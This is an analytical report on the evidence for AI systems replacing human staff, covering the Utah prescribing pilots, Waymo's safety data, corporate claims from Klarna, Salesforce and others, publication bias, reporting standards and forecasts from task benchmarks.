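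A simple calculation shows how much a clean record at each stage would prove. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, independently from one case to the next. The probability of seeing no serious errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

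When *p* is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 patients without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. Among 10,000 later patients, those rates would mean 300 and 60 serious errors.

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing among the first 500. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

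The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every serious error. A physician who sees the AI's proposed prescription first may approve something they would not have chosen, and a harmful reaction may appear only after the review. The test would be stricter if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

Reviewing a weekly sample can show that the error rate is low, but unlike full review, it protects few of the individual patients. If a physician checks 20 of 400 prescriptions a week at random, any particular mistake has a 95% chance of going unchecked. Over a year, the physician would check 1,040 prescriptions, and if none contained a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.3%.

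Utah's pilot has no group of patients who see only a doctor, so it cannot show whether the AI makes more or fewer mistakes than the doctor it replaces. A 0.6% error rate would be alarming if doctors made such errors in 0.01% of cases, but an improvement if they made them in 2%. Randomly assigning some patients to a doctor would allow that comparison, and would be fairly easy to justify for a mild condition like acne.

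In an earlier Utah pilot with staged review, an AI from Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, according to Healthesystems. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, TechTarget reports.

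At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew and about 65 disagreements. Some disagreements may have been matters of judgment, such as whether to see the patient first, and two doctors would not always agree either. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's medical licensing board to urge strong safeguards.

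The first phase is not yet substitution, because a doctor still reads every case. The doctor's work falls sharply only when sampling begins. Nolla remains responsible throughout. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. The 12-month agreement is not a state endorsement of the technology.

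### Waymo's driving record

Waymo's driverless taxis have a far larger record than any prescribing pilot. In November 2026, Fortune reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

No one assigned those trips at random, so Waymo had to construct the human side of the comparison. Its method starts with crashes that police recorded in the cities where it operates and with estimates of how far people drive there. It adjusts the human rate for the particular areas where its cars travel, since a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb. It also raises the rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, because Waymo has to report its own crashes to the federal safety regulator. Multiplying the adjusted rate by Waymo's mileage gives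 the number of crashes that human drivers would have had:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes ÷ expected human crashes)

For example, if people had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave Waymo with about 194. Chance alone would change the result by only two or three percentage points. The adjustments to the human rate matter more. If the true human rate were three per million, the same 194 crashes would be a 76% reduction. For Waymo's advantage to disappear, the estimated human rate would have to be more than five times too high. An error that large is hard to believe, even though the company did the analysis itself.

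The comparison is with average drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or very young. A taxi company deciding whether to replace its staff would want a comparison with sober professionals, and Waymo's lead over them is probably smaller. Even this many miles are too few to show much about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only three or four fatal crashes over the same distance.

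A large total can also hide a weak part of the job. On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. These failures appeared only once the cars were in wide use, because few trips encounter a closed lane with police in front of it. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not count against it in the injury figures, although a human taxi driver could lose their licence for trying to pass a police roadblock.

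## Companies' reports of replacing staff, and the biases in them

Waymo explained how it built its human comparison, so outsiders can dispute each adjustment. Companies that replace office or service staff seldom publish as much. They usually offer a press release, an interview or a few lines in a securities filing, and the company that decided to replace its staff also chooses how to measure the result. These replacements still deserve attention because they are the only trials in which an employer has risked its own service on the outcome.

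### Klarna's assistant

The best-known claim comes from Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) reported that in its first month, a customer service assistant using OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time people. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their issues in less than two minutes, down from 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

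None of the 700 were Klarna employees. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that Klarna bought customer service from outside suppliers. Klarna had needed about 3,000 of the suppliers' workers on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had expected to pay the suppliers and what it would now pay. Klarna's figures don't show whether the suppliers dismissed these workers or moved them to other clients.

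It is also unclear how Klarna arrived at 700. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats come to about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 people answering one customer at a time. Klarna evidently used a different calculation, perhaps one that assumed each worker handled several chats at once, but nobody outside the company can check it.

The figures suggest that the assistant got the easy questions. If the suppliers' 3,000 workers had only answered chats, the assistant would have handled two thirds of the chats but only 23% of the work. Each remaining chat would then have required about six and a half times as much work as each chat the assistant handled. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the workers presumably answered phone calls and emails too. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive that many of Klarna's enquiries are repetitive and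 fairly simple, which makes them ideal for AI.

Klarna's later reports were broadly consistent with its first one. The 2024 results come from its filing to sell shares to the public, as described in The Information's *Klarna’s Measly AI Savings*, and the 2025 ones from an earnings call that Customer Experience Dive covered:

| Report | Equivalent full-time workers | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 | $40 million expected for 2024 |
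| Share filing, on 2024 | More than 800 | $39 million |
| November 2025 | 853 | $60 million |

The $40 million forecast was therefore almost exactly right, at least by Klarna's own accounting. That amount was small compared with the company's $2.9 billion in total expenses for 2024.

Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. It also had 32% more active users, so its cost per user fell by about 10%, which fits a real but modest saving.

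Quality is harder to assess. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna began recruiting people again, and Siemiatkowski promised that customers would always be able to reach a human, as PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports. Yet Klarna continued to report that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff.

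An AI can get the same customer ratings as staff and still give worse service, because the two get different questions. For example, customers with simple questions might rate the AI 4.4 out of 5 when they would have rated a human 4.6, while customers with difficult problems rate the human who helps them 4.4. The ratings are then equal, even though the AI did worse than a human would have on the same questions.

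Klarna had automated the simple part of the job, cut human support too far, and then added some of it back. The new workers were freelancers for the outsourced service operation, and the assistant continued to handle two thirds of enquiries. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still "AI-first" and still not replacing employees who left. Many headlines overstated the change by describing the new hiring as a retreat from AI.

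Klarna's customer service assistant cannot explain much of the fall in the company's own workforce. According to Banking Dive, Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024. By February 2026, Klarna was reporting a fall of 49% since 2022 and crediting "AI-enabled productivity". But the assistant went live in early 2024, after the first 1,175 jobs had gone, and the people it replaced were never on Klarna's payroll.

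Other uses of AI may have helped, but Klarna had also stopped hiring, and a hiring freeze shrinks any company as fast as people leave. The best evidence that Klarna needed fewer people is that its revenue doubled over the same period. This doesn't show how much AI contributed, since a company that had overhired before 2022 could also have grown without replacing those who left.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

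In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles and replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank dropped the plan within weeks. Its measure was the number of calls, which it said the bot had reduced by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union took the dispute to the workplace relations tribunal.

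Both sides could have been right. If weekly calls to staff rose from 50,000 to 51,000 with the bot but would have reached 53,000 without it, the bot saved 2,000 calls a week and staff still had 1,000 more to answer than before. A bank deciding how many people it needs should use the 51,000 figure.

Even if the bot did save staff 2,000 calls a week, that would not justify cutting 45 jobs. On a 37.5-hour week, 45 people work about 1,690 hours, so each call would have had to take about 50 minutes. If a call takes six minutes, the bot saved 200 hours a week, which is the work of five people, or perhaps a few more after allowing for breaks and time between calls. The bank must have been counting on other savings or on further improvement.

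On August 21 the bank reversed the decision. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank's statement that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and reports that the roles were not redundant, according to the bank. The bank apologised and let the workers stay, move to another role or leave. The statement contained no call records, so it is unclear whether the bot performed worse than expected or the bank had misjudged demand.

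Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reports that the bank had described the change as automating simple queries. In The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of using AI as a cover for cutting secure jobs. The bank's admission of an error is at least as consistent with carelessness as with a deliberate pretext. In either case, the mistake came to light because the workers had a union that could contest the numbers. A company without a union could have covered the shortfall with overtime and not disclosed it.

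### Salesforce's support team

Salesforce, which sells business software, made a larger claim about its own support staff. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in an interview in the late summer of 2025 that the company had gone from 9,000 support workers to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people, according to Computing's *Salesforce confirms 4,000 job cuts as AI takes over customer support*. The measure was again a count of contacts. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, and *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that customers rated the two almost identically.

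Salesforce cut its staff by 44% as its AI handled half of the conversations, while Klarna's AI handled two thirds of the chats but saved only about 23% of the labour. One possible reason for the difference is that Salesforce's AI handled a more typical mix of problems. Another is that some of the 4,000 jobs at Salesforce disappeared for other reasons.

Salesforce's explanation partly supports the second reading. After the interview, the company said that it had received fewer support cases, stopped filling vacancies for support engineers, and moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other work. "Cut 4,000 jobs" therefore covers dismissals, unfilled vacancies and transfers, and the company did not say how many of each there were.

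An AI can handle a conversation without solving the customer's problem. Suppose an AI handles 100 conversations and passes 20 to a person. Another 15 customers come back with the same problem, and 10 give up. The company could report 100 conversations handled, or 80 completed without human help, although only 55 customers got what they needed from the AI. Klarna's 25% drop in repeat enquiries is therefore a better measure than its count of chats, though repeat enquiries also fall when customers give up.

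Benioff's figures leave out the handovers, the returning customers and the cost of running the AI. Salesforce also sells Agentforce, the product it used, and Benioff called the company its "customer zero". A vendor in that position gains more from a striking number than from savings on support.

### McDonald's drive-through test

McDonald's ran a much longer trial and published less about how it ended. In 2019 it bought the Californian start-up Apprente, whose voice technology was supposed to make drive-through ordering faster, simpler and more accurate, according to Silicon UK's *McDonald’s Ends Its AI Drive-Through Assistant Experiment*. It developed the system with IBM from 2021. CFO Dive reports that the tests were meant to measure savings and improvements in speed.

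In June 2021 the chief executive of McDonald's, Chris Kempczinski, told investors that its automated drive-through ordering system got about 85% of orders right at ten restaurants in Chicago, and that staff had to take about a fifth of the orders. If a restaurant had 300 drive-through orders a day, staff would have to take 60 of them. An employee would need to stay within reach of the headset all day, so the restaurant could give that person other duties but could hardly do without them. The share of orders that needed no help, 80%, therefore overstates the labour the system saved.

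The test eventually spread to more than 100 restaurants. In June 2024, McDonald's told its franchisees that it would switch the system off by July 26, according to Restaurant Technology News' *McDonald’s Pulls the Plug on Its AI-Powered Order-Taking Technology* (2024). The company gave no public reason, and it did not give a final accuracy rate or the amount of labour saved. Fortune (2024) could not establish whether the system had made service faster, which was one of the test's main aims.

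McDonald's still expected voice ordering to be part of its future, so it had not concluded that AI couldn't do the job. Its rivals continued their own tests. Popeyes in the UK reported 97% accuracy in a pilot, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*.

Popeyes' 97% and McDonald's 85% are comparable only if both companies counted orders or both counted items. Customers care about whether the whole order is right, and an AI that gets each item right 97% of the time would get a four-item order entirely right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

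### People behind the AI

Klarna and McDonald's both acknowledged that people handled part of the work. Two American cases concern companies accused of concealing it.

Presto Automation sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company had misled investors by claiming the system eliminated human order-taking. In fact, the great majority of orders through Presto's own version of the system had needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, agreed to an order to stop such violations, and paid no penalty.

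By late 2023, Presto had disclosed that off-site workers in countries such as the Philippines helped its AI order-taking system with more than 70% of orders. A restaurant using this system might truthfully report that its own staff no longer took orders. Part of the work had moved to cheaper workers abroad, which may save money but is offshoring rather than automation. Fewer than 30% of the orders could count as substitution by AI.

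The allegations about Nate, a shopping app, go further. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases on any online shop. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities and wire fraud, and the SEC brought a parallel civil case. Prosecutors allege that the actual automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors, many of them in a call centre in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors have to prove these allegations, whereas the Presto order contains a regulator's findings.

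A customer who receives the right shoes cannot tell whether a person or the AI filled in the order. Nate's service would therefore have scored well on tests of its output alone. An evaluator has to see the logs, the payroll and the suppliers' invoices to find out whether the AI did the work.

If a company's AI passes difficult cases to an outside supplier and the company reports only the fall in its own headcount, the figure can be correct but misleading, because it leaves out the supplier's workers. Klarna had the opposite problem, since its assistant replaced jobs at suppliers, which its own headcount did not include.

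### When only good results appear

Companies have little reason to announce a trial that saved nothing, and they may not publicize reversals either. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells employment tests, told the Associated Press that some employers quietly undo cuts that had pleased their shareholders (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*).

This silence distorts the record even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose 100 companies each try to replace some staff with AI, and the true saving is zero in every case. Their estimates still vary by chance, because one company has an easy month and another loses a big customer. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the top quarter are those above 6.7 points. When only those 25 companies publish, the average published saving is

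σ × φ(*z*) ÷ *p* = 10 × 0.318 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 12.7 points

Here σ is the standard deviation, *p* is the share of companies that publish, *z* is the cutoff in standard deviations (0.674), and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at that cutoff. Readers would see 25 companies that all report savings of more than 6 points, with an average of about 13. They might well take this agreement as strong evidence. The 75 companies that did not publish would average a loss of about 4 points.

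The bias shrinks as trials get larger. With 25 times as many independent cases, the standard deviation falls from 10 points to 2, and the published average falls to about 2.5. If the true saving were 5 points instead of zero, the published average for the small trials would be nearly 18 points. Readers who know that a result is one of the better ones should therefore assume a smaller saving than the one reported, and lower their estimate further if the trial was small.

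A single company can produce the same distortion by choosing when to report. Suppose its monthly estimates vary independently with the same standard deviation of 10 points, and it announces the best of its first six months. If the true saving is zero, it will on average report a saving of about 13 points.

Stopping early also hides slow effects like those in the debt-collection experiment. Klarna's first announcement came after one month, and Siemiatkowski's admission about quality came roughly 15 months later. Early results can also be too pessimistic, because staff need time to learn what to hand over and engineers need time to fix faults.

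Companies' choice of which work to automate first adds a further bias. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank, Salesforce and McDonald's all started with customer contact, which is high in volume and often follows a standard pattern. Their results are weak evidence about replacing account managers or engineers, even within the same companies. Starting with the most repetitive work makes sense for an employer, but it means analysts can't reasonably apply the savings to the rest of the payroll.

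### Cuts that companies attribute to AI

Employers attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). The count relies on the reasons employers give, so it can include cuts where no AI took over the work.

Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger were among the companies that announced AI-related job cuts in the autumn. Bussewitz notes that these cuts include jobs that companies eliminated to free up money for developing and deploying AI. If an employer dismisses a marketing team to pay for data centres, the cut is AI-related but isn't evidence that an AI can do the team's work.

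Companies can also benefit from citing AI as the reason for lay-offs, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales or a hiring mistake. Leggett wondered how far Klarna had managed its savings for appearances before its share sale. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) cites an analysis that listed AI as a reason for every one of the nearly 4,500 Australian technology lay-offs in the first quarter of 2026. At least some of those jobs were very likely cut mainly because of a failed product or an ordinary merger.

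Some companies, by contrast, have an incentive to hide AI's role in job cuts. An employer that fears a union dispute or bad publicity may call such a cut a restructuring, and one that leaves vacancies unfilled may announce nothing. The count of cuts attributed to AI could therefore understate the work that AI has taken over, even though many of those cuts have other causes. To show whether AI replaced staff in a particular case, the company would have to list the departed employees' duties and who or what now performs each one.

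### A replacement that lasted, and exaggerated reversals

IBM's human resources assistant appears to have lasted. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees, while the company hired more programmers and salespeople. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) puts the share of queries that the assistant answers at 94%. This is again a count of answers, and the other 6% may include the disputes and illnesses that take most of a specialist's time. But the system has been used for years, and its users are IBM's own staff, who could complain if it did not work.

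IBM also appears in lists of companies that regretted replacing people. Information Age reports, without citing any evidence, that IBM cut 8,000 workers in 2023 to introduce automation and then rehired some because its bots lacked empathy. The number is close to a forecast from May 2023, when Krishna said that AI might replace about 30% of 26,000 back-office jobs over five years, which is 7,800, and that IBM would slow or pause hiring for them. Later accounts seem to have misreported this forecast about unfilled vacancies as a mass layoff followed by rehiring.

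Ford's story was also exaggerated as it was retold. In June 2026, the company admitted that its automated quality systems had disappointed. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could produce a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements. Illingworth writes that Ford had let go of the veteran engineers who checked quality, then rehired 350 of them in June. But SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that Ford had hired, promoted or brought back the 350 over three years, and that only some were former employees.

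Any engineers Ford promoted had never been replaced. Ford also told the Associated Press that AI remained important to improving its quality. The case is good evidence that the automated systems could not do the inspection work without experienced engineers, but it only weakly supports the claim that Ford dismissed 350 people and then had to ask them to return.

Surveys of rehiring can be biased too. The recruitment firm Robert Half found that almost one in three American and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later hired for the same or a similar one. A manager who cut ten jobs and refilled one would count the same as a manager who refilled all ten, so the share of jobs that came back may be much lower than a third. But some of the other managers may have made their cuts too recently to regret them. Robert Half also has a financial interest in the result, because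 it earns money when companies hire people. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports a similar share, but it counts companies that expressed regret along with those that rehired, and a company can regret a cut without rehiring anyone.

Two sources report a result from an SHL survey with different denominators. *‘AI rebounding’* (Joshua Hong, 2026) reports that nearly 20% of American workers whom AI had replaced were asked back. SmarterArticles reports that 19.1% of all the American respondents said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return.

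The second version cannot describe actual dismissals. About 160 million people work in the US, so 19.1% would be about 30 million people. Even if Challenger's count had missed 99 of every 100 AI-related cuts, the true total would be only about 10 million in half a year. Respondents may have included times when AI took over one of their tasks, or may have answered carelessly. Among those aged 18 to 24 in the combined American and British sample, the figure was 24%, although many people that age have barely worked long enough to lose a job and be rehired to it.

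Breakdowns attract attention because they are funny, as happened with the AI-run shops. Customers posted videos of McDonald's drive-through system misunderstanding their orders, and these became the best-known evidence about it. If 100 restaurants each take 300 drive-through orders a day, a system that gets 99% right makes 300 mistakes a day, and one that gets 85% right makes 4,500. Either system would give customers plenty to film, so the videos do not help distinguish a nearly competent system from a bad one.

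Reports of failure also go out of date quickly. McDonald's technology came from a company it bought in 2019, years before voice agents used large language models, and Commonwealth Bank's bot dates from mid-2025. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in nine months with newer models and tools. A company that gives up on a weak scaffold after a month has tested only that scaffold, and its verdict may no longer apply by the time a journalist quotes it. Reports of success also go out of date, though to a lesser degree, because a supplier can change the model behind a working service and make it worse.

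### What a credible report would contain

An employer could avoid most of these biases at moderate cost. Suppose a company is considering replacing half of a 200-person support team. Before the trial, it writes down which enquiries the AI will get, how long the trial will last and what result would justify the cuts. The main measure might be the share of customers whose problem is solved and who don't return with it within 30 days. With this plan on file, the company cannot later switch to counting the chats handled or announce only its best month's results.

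It then randomly assigns enquiries, including difficult ones, to the AI or to staff. Reviewers judge a sample of the answers from transcripts that don't show who wrote them.

Every time a person corrects, approves or takes over the AI's work, the system records who stepped in and for how long. The record has to include contractors and the supplier's staff, or the company could repeat Presto's mistake without knowing it. These minutes also belong in the cost:

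cost per solved problem = (AI fees + set-up + human help + repeat work) ÷ problems solved

Suppose an AI system handles 100,000 enquiries, at a cost of $50,000 in AI fees and $40,000 as their share of the set-up costs. That is 90 cents per enquiry, the kind of figure companies put in press releases. If people also spend $120,000 worth of time helping, including repeat work, and the AI solves 84,000 problems with their help, the full cost is $2.50 per solved problem. Human staff who cost $5 per enquiry and solve 90,000 problems would cost $5.56 per solved problem. The AI is still much cheaper, but it leaves 6,000 more customers without a solution, and the company has to decide how much those customers are worth to it.

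A company's report should name the model, its version and the scaffold, and list any changes made during the trial. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a later failure contradicts the result or comes from a different system. The company should publish the same measures again after six and twelve months, along with how many people it rehired and how much overtime it paid.

Medicine has the most developed standards of this kind. CONSORT-AI, which Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published in 2020, extends the usual checklist for reporting randomised trials to trials of AI. It includes items on the version of the system, how people interacted with it, and any analysis of its errors. DECIDE-AI, by Baptiste Vasey and colleagues (2022), covers small early trials with real patients and includes an item on any changes to the system during the study.

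Researchers who test AI models have proposed some reporting standards. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that evaluations should report cost alongside accuracy, because an agent can raise its score by making repeated attempts, which adds to the cost. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for human baselines that includes who the people were and whether they worked under the same conditions as the AI. Neither proposal was designed for an employer deciding whether to dismiss staff.

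In *From Benchmarks to Business Impact*, Shlomov, Oved and colleagues report on an IBM agent that answers recruiters' questions, and observe that businesses have no standard way to evaluate such systems. Their paper discloses more than most company accounts do. The test had 26 tasks, the agent could read data but not change it, and IBM intended it to assist recruiters, not replace them. Even so, the subtitle refers to "Enterprise Production", although the text explains that the agent had not yet reached full production. The paper also gives its main savings as maximums, "up to" 90% of development time and 50% of development cost. An average with a margin of error would have been more useful.

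Workers could check some of these claims, as Commonwealth Bank staff did when they compared the bank's call figures with their own overtime. Cohere's *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap* argues for treating workers as partners in research on automation. In a replacement trial, this could mean showing workers' representatives the plan and the intervention log before the company decides on job cuts.

A public register of trials would do the most to address missing results. Economists and medical researchers already register trials before they start, as Jabarian and Henkel did with their study of AI interviews. If employers did the same, readers could see, for example, that 100 companies had started a trial and 25 had reported a saving, and could ask the other 75 what happened.

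## What role-level evidence implies for forecasts of automation

Many forecasts of automation start from scores on separate tasks and assume that jobs will follow at a similar pace. Simple arithmetic gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a role consists of ten tasks, and an agent does each one acceptably with probability *q*, regardless of how the others go. The probability that it does all ten acceptably is *q*¹⁰:

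| Success rate on each task | Success rate on all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a role consists of ten independent tasks that must all succeed, an agent that improves from 50% to 80% on each task would look impressive on a benchmark but still fail in the role about nine times out of ten. A smaller improvement, from 80% to 99% on each task, raises its success rate in the whole role from 11% to 90%. Someone who tracked only whole roles would therefore see almost no change for a long time, then a sudden, large increase.

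Those last few points of reliability may take years. In METR's 2025 data, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the length of task a model could complete to about a quarter. Epoch AI extended this pattern and estimated that a model with a 50% chance of completing hour-long tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of under a minute. METR found that task length was doubling every seven months. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% on tasks of the same length would take about 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years, and going from 50% to 95% would take about two and a half years. These figures are rough because METR has little data at such high success rates.

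### Uneven tasks, shared errors and help from colleagues

The table assumes that an agent is equally good at all ten tasks. An agent with a 99% chance of success on nine of them and a 10% chance on the tenth still averages 90%, but it completes the whole role only 9% of the time instead of 35%. Agents are uneven in practice. OpenAI's estimates for its own researchers' work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves models to users.

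Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that has misunderstood how a company works may get everything wrong in the same week. In the extreme case, an agent with a 90% success rate on each task does all ten of a week's tasks correctly in 90% of weeks and fails at all ten in the rest. Perfect weeks are then far more common than in the table, but a week in which everything goes wrong could do more damage than ten scattered mistakes.

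On CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were concentrated in particular workdays. If it had had the same 68.2% chance of success on every attempt at every workday, it would have solved about 32% of workdays on all three attempts, but it solved 50.0%. An employer who could predict which workdays the agent was likely to fail could assign it only the rest.

Colleagues catch some of an agent's mistakes before they matter. If they fix 80% of the errors of an agent that is right 90% of the time, its effective success rate rises to 98%, and its chance of getting ten tasks in a row right rises from 35% to 82%. But the repairs take colleagues' time, so part of the job has moved to them. A fair comparison would also count the repairs that a human in the same role needs.

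Employers can also redesign jobs. Suppose ten people each do the same ten tasks, all equally long, and an agent can reliably do eight of them. The agent would fail a trial for any of the ten jobs. But if the employer can separate the tasks, two people could do the remaining work for the whole team, and the employer could cut the other eight jobs. Role-level trials can therefore underestimate job losses, although splitting the work this way loses some of the context that one person had from doing all the tasks.

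### Economic models of the remaining human tasks

Economists have studied the same problem as a question about output. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), Michael Kremer modelled production as a chain of tasks whose qualities multiply. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In simplified form:

output = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

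Here *B* is the output when every task goes perfectly, and each *q* is the quality of one task, between 0 and 1. Doing one task at half quality halves the value of everything else. Likewise, a machine that improves nine tasks makes it more valuable to do the tenth well. A worker who still does the tenth task could earn more while AI takes over most of their former duties.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes how much the firm gains from automating the next. A firm may find it best to automate several tasks together or none at all, so steady improvement in AI could change jobs suddenly. The model also implies that adding up exposure ratings task by task will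 overestimate displacement.

Weak-link models, such as the one in Charles Jones's *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), concentrate on how much people can produce. In the strictest version, every product requires a fixed amount of every task. If machines take over a share *s* of the working time at negligible cost and people move to the remaining tasks, then

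output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Automating half of the work doubles output per worker, and automating 90% of it raises output per worker tenfold. If AI does a share *s* of the work, the number of workers a firm needs, as a multiple of its former staff, is (1 − *s*) times the factor by which sales grow. If AI does 80% of the work and lower prices triple sales, the firm needs 60% of its former staff. If sales rise sixfold, it needs 20% more staff. But once AI can do the last task too, the firm needs no workers, however much it sells. Steady employment in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that the occupation will last.

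Strict weak-link models probably overstate how secure the last human tasks in a job are. A surgical team can't leave out a step, but a small business may decide it doesn't need a designer's finishing touches on a leaflet. The business then removes the human task by lowering its acceptance standard, without any improvement in AI.

### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

A forecaster can also extend a trend in trial results. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) suits this better than most trials because it has used the same 240 freelance projects since October 2025. A score can't pass 100%, so it makes little sense to extend it in a straight line. The usual solution is to convert each score *p* into log-odds:

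log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Log-odds are zero at 50% and have no upper limit. The best score rose from 2.5% (log-odds of −3.66) at the end of October 2025 to 15.8% (−1.67) in early July 2026. Its log-odds therefore rose by 2.0 in a little over eight months, or about 0.24 a month. At the same pace, the best score would reach 50% about seven months later, around the beginning of February 2027.

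Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in the comparisons Anthropic published in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Fable 5.2's score corresponds to 99 of 240 projects, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 48%. The straight line gives only 34% for that date, so it probably rises too slowly.

Drawing a new line from October 2025 to each later record shows how unstable the forecast is:

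| Latest score used | Gain in log-odds per month | Date for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.17% (February 2026) | 0.15 | November 2027 |
| 15.8% (July 2026) | 0.24 | February 2027 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | 0.27 | December 2026 |

The forecast date moved almost a year earlier in nine months. The forecast is unstable partly because its starting point is based on only six successful projects. The true rate in October 2025 could have been anywhere from 1.2% to 5.3%. Combined with July's score, that range alone puts the 50% date anywhere from December 2026 to June 2027.

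The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Hinchcliffe notes that the best score had been doubling roughly every three months and warns against projecting that pace to 2030. Extending it from July gives about 40% for November, which is closer to the actual result than the log-odds line, but it also gives an impossible score of more than 100% by the spring of 2027.

Between October and July, the set-up changed along with the models, with new tools, a critic agent and larger budgets. If those changes account for half of the gain in log-odds, the models account for only 1.0, and at that pace they would reach 50% in late August 2027. Future improvements to the set-up could also raise scores, but not always by as much, since an evaluator can introduce a critic only once.

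Larger budgets also stop making sense as they approach the price of the project. The limit for Claude Fable 5 was $150 a project, and the median project cost the client $200. Lower prices have the same effect as a larger budget. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces lower prices than for the previous versions, so the same $150 would buy more attempts and checking.

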